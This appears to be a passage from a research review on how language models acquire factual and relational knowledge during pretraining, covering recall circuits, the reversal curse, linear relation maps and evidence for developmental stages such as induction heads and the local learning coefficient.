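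Model size changes how often something must appear in training for a model to learn it, but the evidence on rare facts is mixed. In LMEnt, going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts with at least 100 shared passages but made little difference to rarer ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that, among OLMo models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, wider models learned rare tasks that smaller ones missed. Those tasks involved comparing and adding, so every example helped the model learn the same rule. Examples of other facts don't help a model learn a rare fact in this way, which may be why the results differ.

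### How the recall machinery grows

The biography experiments suggest that a model first develops a way to recall facts and then learns the facts themselves. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) looked for a comparable sequence in OLMo-7B. For 160 facts from ten relations, it traced which attention heads contributed to each prediction at 40 checkpoints and in the final model. It called a head general if it contributed across whole sentences, and answer-specific if it contributed only to the answers of particular facts. Other heads specialised in the answers to one relation.

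At the first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, 113 of the model's 1,024 heads were active in these predictions. By the end, 423 were active. The number of general heads, which many predictions share, rose from 94 to 233, while relation-specific heads rose from 8 to 78 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head kept its role 95% of the time, compared with 48% for an answer-specific head.

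Hakimi and colleagues also report that the answer-specific heads in the final model overlapped by only 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those at the previous checkpoint. That checkpoint was trained on 838 billion tokens and the final model on 2.7 trillion, so the low overlap does not necessarily mean that the heads were extremely unstable at the end of training. The feed-forward layers looked more stable than the heads, perhaps because the researchers treated each layer as a single unit and could not see changes among its neurons.

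The model's accuracy first reached 80% at 104 billion tokens for a group of relations whose answers are mostly places, such as capitals and company headquarters. For relations whose answers are people's names, such as authors and film directors, it reached 80% at 293 billion. The correct name was often among the model's ten most probable answers before it became the most probable. Hakimi and colleagues think that names took longer because the training data contain more well-known people than well-known places, so a model that has learned what kind of answer to give has more candidates to rule out when the answer is a person.

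Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, give the most detailed account of a recall circuit changing as a model learns new facts, though they started from models that had already finished pretraining. They trained four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on invented people and repeatedly identified the connections that mattered most for recalling the new facts. If $P(e)$ is connection $e$'s share of the total importance, the entropy

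$$H=-\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$$

falls as a few connections come to dominate. In every model it fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The change came after seven passes through the data in the smallest model and after a single pass in the two largest.

Ou and colleagues call the period before this turning point formation and the period after it optimisation. To check that the change mattered, they combined the set of connections from one checkpoint with the weights from others. By the end of training, the sets of connections from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those from before it. During formation, the middle and later layers developed the heads that extract an attribute. The earlier layers then kept improving what they stored about each person. This resembles the order in the biography experiments, where the circuit for extracting an attribute formed before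 the model had stored many facts.

The models also learned new facts more easily about familiar people than about unfamiliar ones, and frequent facts more easily than rare ones. But a pretrained model can already recall facts about real people, so the formation period may partly be the model adapting its existing mechanisms to the artificial sentences. These results therefore don't show when the circuit first formed in pretraining.

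### One fact can arrive more than once

Suppose a model can answer "What is the capital of France?" and can also handle multiple-choice questions in general. If it keeps each fact in one place, it should also be able to pick Paris from a list. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this prediction on 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, nearly all from pretraining. They used 230 facts and six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$, the prediction is

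$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\text{any other format}),\,E(t)\big),$$

where $E(t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model can handle the format at all. It failed for 47.9% of the fact–format pairs they could test, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

The model counted as handling a format once it could retrieve just a quarter of the facts in it, so some facts that missed their expected date may have arrived soon afterwards, as the model got better at the format. But evidence from finished models also suggests that a fact is stored separately for different formats. For facts about official languages, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had small sets of attention heads and neurons, each tied to a particular fact in a particular format. Switching off such a set cut performance on that combination by 29–89% on average, depending on the format, and changed performance elsewhere by no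 more than 8%.

Facts that the model could produce unaided were usually available in other formats too, but the reverse was less often true. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a similar order in eight models fine-tuned on invented facts. The models could tell whether a statement of a new fact was true before they could supply the fact. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge statements declined more slowly. A fact that seems to disappear between two checkpoints may therefore survive in a form that an open question doesn't reveal.

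### Shared machinery, separate facts

In Zucchet and colleagues' main experiment, the model did learn the facts during the same period, but every person appeared equally often and the model used the same circuit for all of them. In ordinary text, some facts appear millions of times and others hardly at all. OLMo could recall most of Liu and colleagues' English facts after an eighth of the training they traced, while models of similar design still can't recall most obscure facts when training ends. After the earliest part of training, models seem to learn facts one by one, mainly in order of frequency, and they later forget some of them.

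The machinery for recalling facts is more likely to have its own formation period. The biography experiments provide direct evidence for this, and the early dominance of general heads in OLMo is consistent with it, but none of these experiments found the plateau in natural text. Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint had been trained on about 170 billion tokens, by which time OLMo could already recall many common facts. An experiment to find the plateau would have to add invented facts during the first few tens of billions of tokens and test whether the model gains more from each exposure once the recall circuit has formed.

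Abilities that draw on many facts may also develop in phases. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare entities and finds the same phases in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, changing the mixture of training data changed which phases appeared and when.

Once recall works, each exposure to a fact moves the model towards learning it. Nothing in these experiments suggests a later stage at which the fact would suddenly appear, so a developer worried about one dangerous fact may have no distinct window to watch for. When the model learns the fact depends mostly on how often the data state it, in how many different wordings, and how much other text comes in between.

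## When a relation generalises beyond the facts seen

A model that outputs "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" may have stored only that one link. Researchers test for relation-level generalisation in three ways. An inversion test gives the model the fact that one person is another's father and requires it to infer who is whose son. A symmetry test uses relations that hold both ways, such as "spouse" or "friend". The third kind of test applies a relation to entities that the training text never connected, or never mentioned.

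Inversion tests are easy to misread, because a question can reverse the relation, the order of the names, or both. Suppose the training text says "Adam is the father of Ben", and Ben is male:

| Question | Answer | Inverse relation? | Names in reverse order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam is the father of whom? | Ben | No | No |
| Who is the son of Adam? | Ben | Yes | No |
| Who is the father of Ben? | Adam | No | Yes |
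| Ben is the son of whom? | Adam | Yes | Yes |

Swapping the two names in a true statement can make it false. For example, "a canary is a bird" becomes "a bird is a canary", which is not always true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the question uses the proper inverse of the original relation.

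### The reversal curse

In early experiments, models failed almost completely when a question reversed the order in which they had learned a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as which film Daphne Barrington directed. Each fact came in 30 wordings that all kept the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions in that order and 0.1% in the reverse order. When a reversed question asked for a name, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help, although models could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt.

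GPT-4 showed a milder version with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still do worse on reverse questions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even training on trillions of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare. They got much better results by also training on reversed text in which names stayed intact.

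The usual explanation for the reversal curse is that a sentence like "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the model to predict Bob from Alice, but not Alice from Bob. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer. If the model is trained only on such sentences, it gives every possible wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" gives the correct wife a higher score, although these sentences contain no information about who married whom. They train the model to predict each name from itself. Gradient descent favours weights with a small sum of singular values, and the weights with the smallest sum that fit both kinds of sentence also connect Bob to Alice.

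In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, adding such sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50%. The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" already point in opposite directions, so it explains how a model could fail to apply an inverse it knows, but not how the model learns that inverse.

A model that answers in both directions may still store each direction of the fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared next-token training with methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. Models trained on next-token prediction scored near zero on reversed questions, even on a data set that gave almost all the other facts in both directions. Models trained with the fill-in methods did much better, but dropped to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked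 for. In these models, a fact and its reverse had very different representations, and the researchers found no consistent linear step from one to the other, though a non-linear connection remains possible.

### What models inferred from a knowledge graph

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (January 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues generated training text from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts written as triplets, so they knew exactly what their models were trained on. Each main sample described a small group of invented people in seven facts, with both directions of every inverse and symmetric relation. Another 500 samples gave only one direction. The researchers trained models built like GPT-2 on all this text, then trained them to answer questions about the main samples only.

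The researchers tested the models on facts stated in the 500 samples, the missing directions of those facts, and relations between new people who appeared only in the prompt. For the last kind, the models had to complete prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of".

With 2,000 training samples, a 12-layer model recalled over 95% of the stated jobs and supplied over 95% of the missing family and friendship facts, but it scored near zero on new people. With 10,000 samples, it completed 95% of the inversion prompts and 97% of the symmetry prompts about new people. As the data grew further, its accuracy on the missing facts fell, dropping below 5% at 200,000 samples. Zhu and colleagues think the model had too many names to remember, since deeper models did better.

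Variety mattered as well as quantity. With 10,000 samples but only one paragraph about each group instead of ten, the model scored 13.5% on inversion for new people. Combining two relations was harder. When the model had to infer someone's grandfather from two facts about who was whose father, it scored near zero with 50,000 samples and 47.6% with 100,000.

These results compare models trained on different amounts of data, but Zhu and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training in one setting with 20,000 samples. Accuracy on new people jumped to nearly perfect at around the twentieth pass through the data, before the model got good at supplying missing facts about people in its training text. A model can therefore acquire something like a rule before it can reliably recall the facts the rule applies to.

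A model could pass either test without understanding the relation. It could answer "Who is the son of A?" by giving the person whose name came after A's in the text it had read. The near-zero scores on new people at 2,000 samples make this plausible. The prompts about new people mention only two names, so a model could also succeed by giving whichever name isn't B. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are possible. Adding "B is a friend of C" to the prompt would make the test harder, because the model would have to use the relation to choose between A and C.

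They repeated the prompt test on the smallest pretrained GPT-2 model after training it further on different numbers of samples:

| Added samples | Inversion | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 23% |
| 20,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 38% | 38% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 99% |

The model had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, yet it needed many more consistent examples to do well on this test. The paper gives no result between 30,000 and 50,000 samples and generally reports single runs, so the jump may be less abrupt than it looks. The test also allows the same shortcut as before, so the model may have learned which name to copy.

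### Text order or missing understanding?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail on reversed questions mainly because of the order of the text, not because they don't understand the relation. Their best evidence is that reversing the names lowered accuracy about as much for symmetric relations, such as "friend", as for inverse ones. A symmetric relation has no separate inverse to learn, so a model whose only problem was understanding inverses should answer questions about it in either order.

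The direction of the questions also explains why, in the main experiment, the model supplied over 95% of the missing family facts but correctly answered at most about half of the questions about family facts it had read. The questions about missing facts followed the order of the text, while those about stated facts reversed it.

Their other evidence is weaker. There was almost no gap between the two orders for job facts, but the training text stated those facts in both orders, so the model did not need to infer one from the other. A diffusion language model, which doesn't write from left to right, also had almost no gap, but they could compare it only on recall of stated facts. They did not test reversed questions on the pretrained GPT-2, so a model trained on ordinary text might fail for both reasons.

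However, models can sometimes overcome this dependence on order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out every statement of who someone's father or mother was. The models had to infer these facts from others that gave the names in the opposite order, such as who someone's son was. Some did so with nearly perfect accuracy.

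The outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Every model failed with weight decay below 1.0, and at higher values some runs succeeded while others with the same settings failed. Zhu and colleagues used only 0.1, which may be one reason they found such a strong effect of order. The task was also easier than recalling an arbitrary name, because family members shared a surname and a guess among the family's possible fathers would be right about a third of the time.

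In a successful model, a matrix $M_r$ for each relation could be used to score whether subject $s$ and object $o$ belonged together:

$$f_r(s,o)=s^{T}M_r\,o=o^{T}M_r^{T}s .$$

This structure helps with inversion because, in the second form, swapping the two people only requires transposing the matrix. The transposed matrix for "husband" should therefore work for "wife", and it did in the successful model but not in the failed one. In successful models, changing who a woman's husband was also tended to change the answers about her children's father.

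### Matching one set of entities to another

Hinton's network matched people in an English family to those in an Italian one. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave a one-layer transformer a similar task. Two sets of entities had the same pattern of relations, and the model had to infer some of the matches between them after learning the rest. It first learned the training facts, then how to combine two facts into a new one, and last how to match entities by their roles. The late arrival of matching resembles Gentner's relational shift in children.

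Matching was also the most fragile ability. It never appeared when the data had only 100 relations, it did not reliably improve with model size, and in some runs it appeared and then vanished. Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 made it appear sooner, while 1.0 prevented it. Kim and colleagues needed weight decay of at least 1.0 for inversion, so a setting that helps one kind of generalisation in one model may block another kind in another.

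The order of the data may matter too. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) finds that, in a simplified transformer, a property learned for one entity can carry over to a similar one if the model learns the similarity before the property or learns both together, but not if it learns the property first.

### One map for a whole relation

The evidence from large models trained on ordinary text is different. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear map, the $W_R\,v_S+b_R$ introduced earlier, could replace most of the model's computation for a relation. They built the map for "plays the instrument" as follows:

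1. They took eight musicians and recorded the model's representation of each one at a middle layer.
2. For each musician, they calculated how small changes in that representation would affect the final layer's output.
3. They averaged the results to get one matrix and one offset, and scaled up the matrix because it underestimated the size of the changes.
4. They applied the map to other musicians and compared its answers with the model's own.

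The share of matching answers is the map's faithfulness. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. For company chief executives it never exceeded 6%, although the model correctly named the heads of 69 companies. A second measure, causality, tests whether researchers can use the map to control the model. For example, they ran the map backwards to find a change to Miles Davis's representation that should make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

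A good map doesn't mean that the model can infer new facts. By the middle layers, the representation of Miles Davis may already contain "trumpet" because earlier layers have retrieved it. The maps worked much worse on the subject's initial embedding, which comes before this retrieval. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) supports this account in seven models, where the amount of information already added to the subject predicted the map's faithfulness. A map from musicians to instruments also can't be reversed to identify a musician, since many musicians play the trumpet.

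Failure to find a map is also hard to interpret. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained probes on many more examples and found that answers were linearly readable for several kinds of subject. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first, the probes scored 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from estimating a map from only eight examples, although the probes show only that the answer is readable.

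### How often the pairs must occur

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for these maps at eight OLMo checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. They also counted how often each relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text by each checkpoint. This count correlated with causality at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of the subjects or objects alone.

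The maps became nearly perfect, with an average causality above 0.9, once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Average appearances per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | About 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | About 4,000 |

It did not matter when in training a relation reached the threshold. Some frequent relations already had good maps at the first checkpoint, so the study does not cover their formation. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so a few very common pairs could raise them. Since nobody varied the frequencies experimentally, something else about the frequent relations, such as having fewer possible answers, might help the maps form.

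Accuracy sometimes rises before the map's causality and sometimes after it. When stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average, the 7-billion-parameter model could name the constellation of 84% of the stars tested, but the map's causality was only 44%. For the country that a food comes from, causality at one point was 65% while accuracy was only 42%. Such gaps narrowed with more training, and by the end the two measures differed by 11% or less on average.

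Merullo and colleagues also tried to use how well the maps worked to estimate how often a name had occurred in the training data. For relations the estimator was not trained on, its estimate for an object was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points better than with the model's answer probabilities and accuracy alone. An estimator built on OLMo was within a factor of ten for 65% of objects in GPT-J, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. An estimator built on GPT-J was within a factor of ten for 49% of objects in OLMo, compared with 41% for always guessing the average.

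The method did much worse at estimating how often a subject and object occurred together. For OLMo, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing the average. Individual estimates could also be very far off. The name "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the method estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry. Outsiders could use the method to get a rough idea of what a secret data set contains, but they could not rely on its estimate for a particular name.

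### Do relational categories need fine-tuning?

Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, argues that pretraining alone does not organise relations into abstract categories. BERT is an older language model that learned by filling in hidden words. Gawin gave it 3,600 concept pairs in three groups: taxonomic (a dog is an animal), part–whole (a wheel is part of a car) and functional (a stove is used for cooking). He examined the single vector BERT uses to summarise its whole input.

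If BERT organised pairs by relation, two part–whole pairs should have more similar vectors than a part–whole pair and a functional one. Before fine-tuning, the correlation between the actual similarities and this ideal pattern was 0.04. After Gawin trained BERT to sort pairs into the three groups, the correlation was 0.77. Even before this training, a simple classifier using BERT's vectors could identify the right group for 79% of unseen pairs.

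The method doesn't support the conclusion that relational categories need fine-tuning. The similarity measure uses the whole vector, which also reflects the two concepts themselves. If the relation occupies only a few directions, a classifier can find it while overall similarity barely changes. The ideal pattern is questionable too, because the taxonomic group combines "is a" with "distinct from", and a model could represent both relations well without representing them similarly.

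The rise to 0.77 is expected after training a model to produce exactly those three labels. It doesn't show that fine-tuning gave BERT a more abstract understanding, since Gawin did not test a relation outside the training categories. The 79% doesn't prove abstraction either, because the second term of a functional pair is often an action and the classifier may have recognised the type of word. The experiment shows that these three groups did not dominate one vector in one finished model. GPT-2 also did badly on Zhu and colleagues' test at first, but it improved with more next-token prediction, without anyone labelling the relations.

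### Relations in mature models

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, October 2026) gives better evidence of abstract relational structure. It reports tests of 11 open-weight models on family trees, age comparisons and other relations. Each prompt stated two relationships, and the model had to infer a third. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually do this without fine-tuning for the task, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

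To find out how the models represented the relations, the researchers combined activations from two prompts:

1. A model read "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol".
2. It separately read "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona".
3. The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve".
4. They asked the model about Eve.

If the activations at "Eve" had contained the fact that her mother is Daisy, the model should have answered "Daisy". Instead it treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had kept the structure of the first family and put a new name in Beth's place. This suggests that the activation $a$ for a name $n$ in role $r$ is roughly a sum of two separate parts:

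$$a(n,r)\approx\phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{role}}(r).$$

The difference between two roles should then be the same whatever the names. Qin and colleagues calculated such a difference from one set of names and used it to swap the roles of two people in another family. The models mostly stored the stated links separately and combined them only when asked a two-step question, with some exceptions in family trees.

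The two directions of a relation still depended on different stored information. The researchers edited a small part of this information to make a model answer that Beth's mother was Daisy, but it continued to answer that Alice's daughter was Beth. Coda-Forno and colleagues found a similar separation for facts learned in training, but in the Beth example the model could answer correctly in both directions before the edit.

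These experiments used finished models, so they don't show when the structure forms. They also concern relations stated in the prompt. GPT-4 could reverse such relations even when it failed to reverse facts from its training. A developer who wants to know whether a checkpoint can reverse what it has learned therefore has to test it without stating the fact in the prompt.

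## Whether learning falls into distinct stages

The second premise of the argument for developmental windows is that learning falls into stages that researchers can locate. Dividing a training curve into segments is not enough to show this, because some methods could divide even a smooth curve into phases. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a technique that fits a statistical model with several hidden states to a run's metrics and treats each switch between states as a possible transition.

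A transition is better evidence of a stage if it recurs at about the same point in training when developers repeat the run with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and often the order of the data. It should also appear in more than one measure, ideally one from the model's output and one from its internals. And it should mark a change in how the model computes its predictions, since accuracy can improve without such a change.

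### Jumps created by the choice of metric

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in ability come from the way researchers score answers. They were discussing differences between small and large models, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

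| Each token correct | Whole answer correct | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 60% | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | −3.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | −2.2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | −1.1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | −0.1 |

A researcher who scored only complete answers would see almost nothing for the first three checkpoints and then a steep rise, although the log-probability improves steadily throughout. The model would also seem to learn longer answers later, even when it knows their tokens as well as those of shorter ones. If it gets each token right 80% of the time, it gets 51% of three-token answers right but only 11% of ten-token answers.

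Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous metrics, but they allowed that some real discontinuities might exist, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes. That paper reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small transformers, including word length and vocabulary. Those two measures are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model's output and its internals.

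*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on checkpoints, using two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

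This result rules out the simplest version of Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for these exams, but it doesn't show that the models suddenly acquired the knowledge the exams test. A model also has to learn how to choose from a list, and the Olmo 3 checkpoints showed that a model may recall a fact in one format but not in another. The threshold could be the point where the models learned the multiple-choice format. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly concludes that the dispute is partly about what a score implies for mastery of the task, as well as whether the metric is continuous.

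### Induction heads

The best-established transition in language models concerns text that repeats itself. If a passage contains the tokens A B C and later A B, a good guess for the next token is C. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a circuit of two attention heads that makes this guess:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it. The representation of C then includes the information that B came before it.
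2. When the model reaches the second B, an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that followed an earlier B. It finds C and raises C's probability.

To see when this ability appeared, the researchers subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. A loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th would give a score of −0.4, meaning the additional context improved the prediction. In their models, the score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a small bump.

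To test whether the heads caused the improvement or only coincided with it, the researchers altered the architecture so that every head could combine information about a token with information about the one before it. This gave the models the first step of the circuit from the start. One-layer models, which otherwise never learned to use context this way, then did so, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. Few other claims about stages have this kind of causal support.

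The transition may still be less abrupt inside the model than its behavior suggests. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more induction-like. The heads' contributions added up, and only their combined effect changed sharply. Some induction heads also take on another role later in training, so a model can keep an ability while the components behind it change.

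### Phases in word predictions

The broadest search for stages in behaviour is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, which covers 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and include two architectures, Mamba and RWKV, that are not transformers. The researchers recorded the log-probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences. They then tried to predict these numbers from three simple quantities:

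$$\log p_{\text{model}}\approx \beta_1\log p_{\text{word}}+\beta_5\log p_{\text{5-gram}}+\beta_s\,\text{similarity}+c .$$

$p_{\text{word}}$ is how common the word is in the training text. The 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the four words before it, estimated from shorter sequences when the full five-word sequence never appears in the text. Similarity measures how close the word is in meaning to the preceding words. The coefficients show how closely the model's predictions follow each quantity when the other two are held constant.

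In every model, the coefficients for word frequency and similarity first rose sharply. The frequency coefficient then fell while the 5-gram coefficient rose, and eventually all the changes slowed. Runs with different seeds were almost indistinguishable. After step 80, even models with different architectures gave word probabilities that correlated at 0.93 or more when trained on the same text in the same order.

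Together, the three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. This peak came early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence and the models knew very little. The share then fell, though it stayed above 50% even in the largest models. Most of the improvement on standard benchmarks came after the peak.

The order of these phases is more dependable than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier than smaller ones, but of two models built like GPT-2, the larger reached them later. Models that read a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia usually reached the phases in fewer steps as well. A developer therefore can't use the token count at which a phase occurred in one training setup to predict when it will occur in another. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about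 2 billion tokens, so their later development is unknown.

The phases recur across seeds, but that alone doesn't show that the models compute differently from one phase to the next. A model whose predictions resemble 5-gram frequencies might be using stored word sequences or something more general that gives similar predictions. The final phase also has no sharp boundary, because it begins when the curves start to level off.

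### Phases in the shape of representations

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for stages inside models. They ran thousands of text samples through checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia and collected the final layer's representation of the last token in each sample. They then measured how many directions these representations effectively used. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$, the effective rank is

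$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Variation spread equally over 100 directions gives a value of 100. If one direction has 90% of the variation and the other 99 share the rest equally, the value is only about 2.2.

Li and colleagues found three phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in two sizes of OLMo 2, although the loss fell almost steadily throughout. In the phase they call warmup, the effective rank collapsed while the developers were raising the learning rate at the start of the run, and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. In the entropy-seeking phase, the rank grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short sequences in the training text. In the compression-seeking phase, the rank fell as the variation became more concentrated in the strongest directions.

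A second measure, how quickly variation declines from the strongest direction to the weakest, showed the same phases. Both measures come from the same set of numbers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The link with short sequences is better evidence because it connects the internal change to behaviour.

The researchers reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with the usual language-model loss. The final compression occurred only when some words were much more common than others and the representations had fewer dimensions than there were words. With squared error, which the linear theory of mode learning assumes, the representations simply expanded until they levelled off. The phases therefore depend on the loss function as well as the data.

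This study also connects most directly to facts. In Pythia, accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, in which a model has to supply the answer to a general-knowledge question, rose suddenly and mostly during compression. The researchers suggest that TriviaQA depends on the longer-range patterns that models learn in this phase.

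Steady improvement can look sudden on TriviaQA because a model has to get a complete name right. The steadier gains on SciQ are consistent with the models accumulating knowledge throughout training and later becoming able to produce it unaided. Measuring the log-probability of the correct TriviaQA answers at each checkpoint would help distinguish gradual learning from a real jump.

It is also unclear whether the strongest directions hold the knowledge. Removing the ten strongest from the finished 1-billion-parameter Pythia model left its SciQ accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.9% compared with 83.8%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational and note that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model may go through further rounds of expansion and compression. If so, compression alone would not identify a particular point in the model's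 development.

### The local learning coefficient

Many tests for stages require researchers to know what to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is an attempt to avoid this requirement. It describes how far a model's weights can move before the loss gets noticeably worse.

Consider a single weight $w$ whose best value is zero. If the loss rises as $w^2$, the values that keep it below a tolerance $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter narrows this range by a factor of 10. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the bottom of the valley is flatter, and the range narrows by a factor of only 3.2. For a model with many weights, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as

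$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. The first weight has an LLC of 1/2 and the second 1/4, while a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A high LLC means that the data constrain the weights in many directions, and researchers interpret it as a sign of a more complex solution.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a language model. Researchers start from a checkpoint's weights $w^*$, take many noisy training steps while pulling the weights back towards $w^*$, and record how much higher the loss $\ell$ is on average:

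$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\big).$$

The factor $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

The reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different weights can give the same predictions. In this theory, a learner that follows Bayes' rule and has seen $n$ examples prefers approximately the region of weights with the lowest $n\ell+\lambda\ln n$, where $\ell$ is the region's loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 30. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 19,800 examples, then switches to the complex one. Language models don't learn by Bayes' rule, so this is only an analogy for their training.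 The LLC also strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a model usually isn't at one halfway through training.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried the method on a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed a boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve briefly levelled off, then checked what had changed between boundaries:

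| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which word tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No major change found |

The method thus separated the two steps of the induction circuit without information about attention heads. Similar divisions appeared with other seeds. The heads of the induction circuit had begun to work together before step 6,500, so the boundaries don't mark the very start of each mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up in the LLC of a whole model, and they don't claim that other models will go through the same stages.

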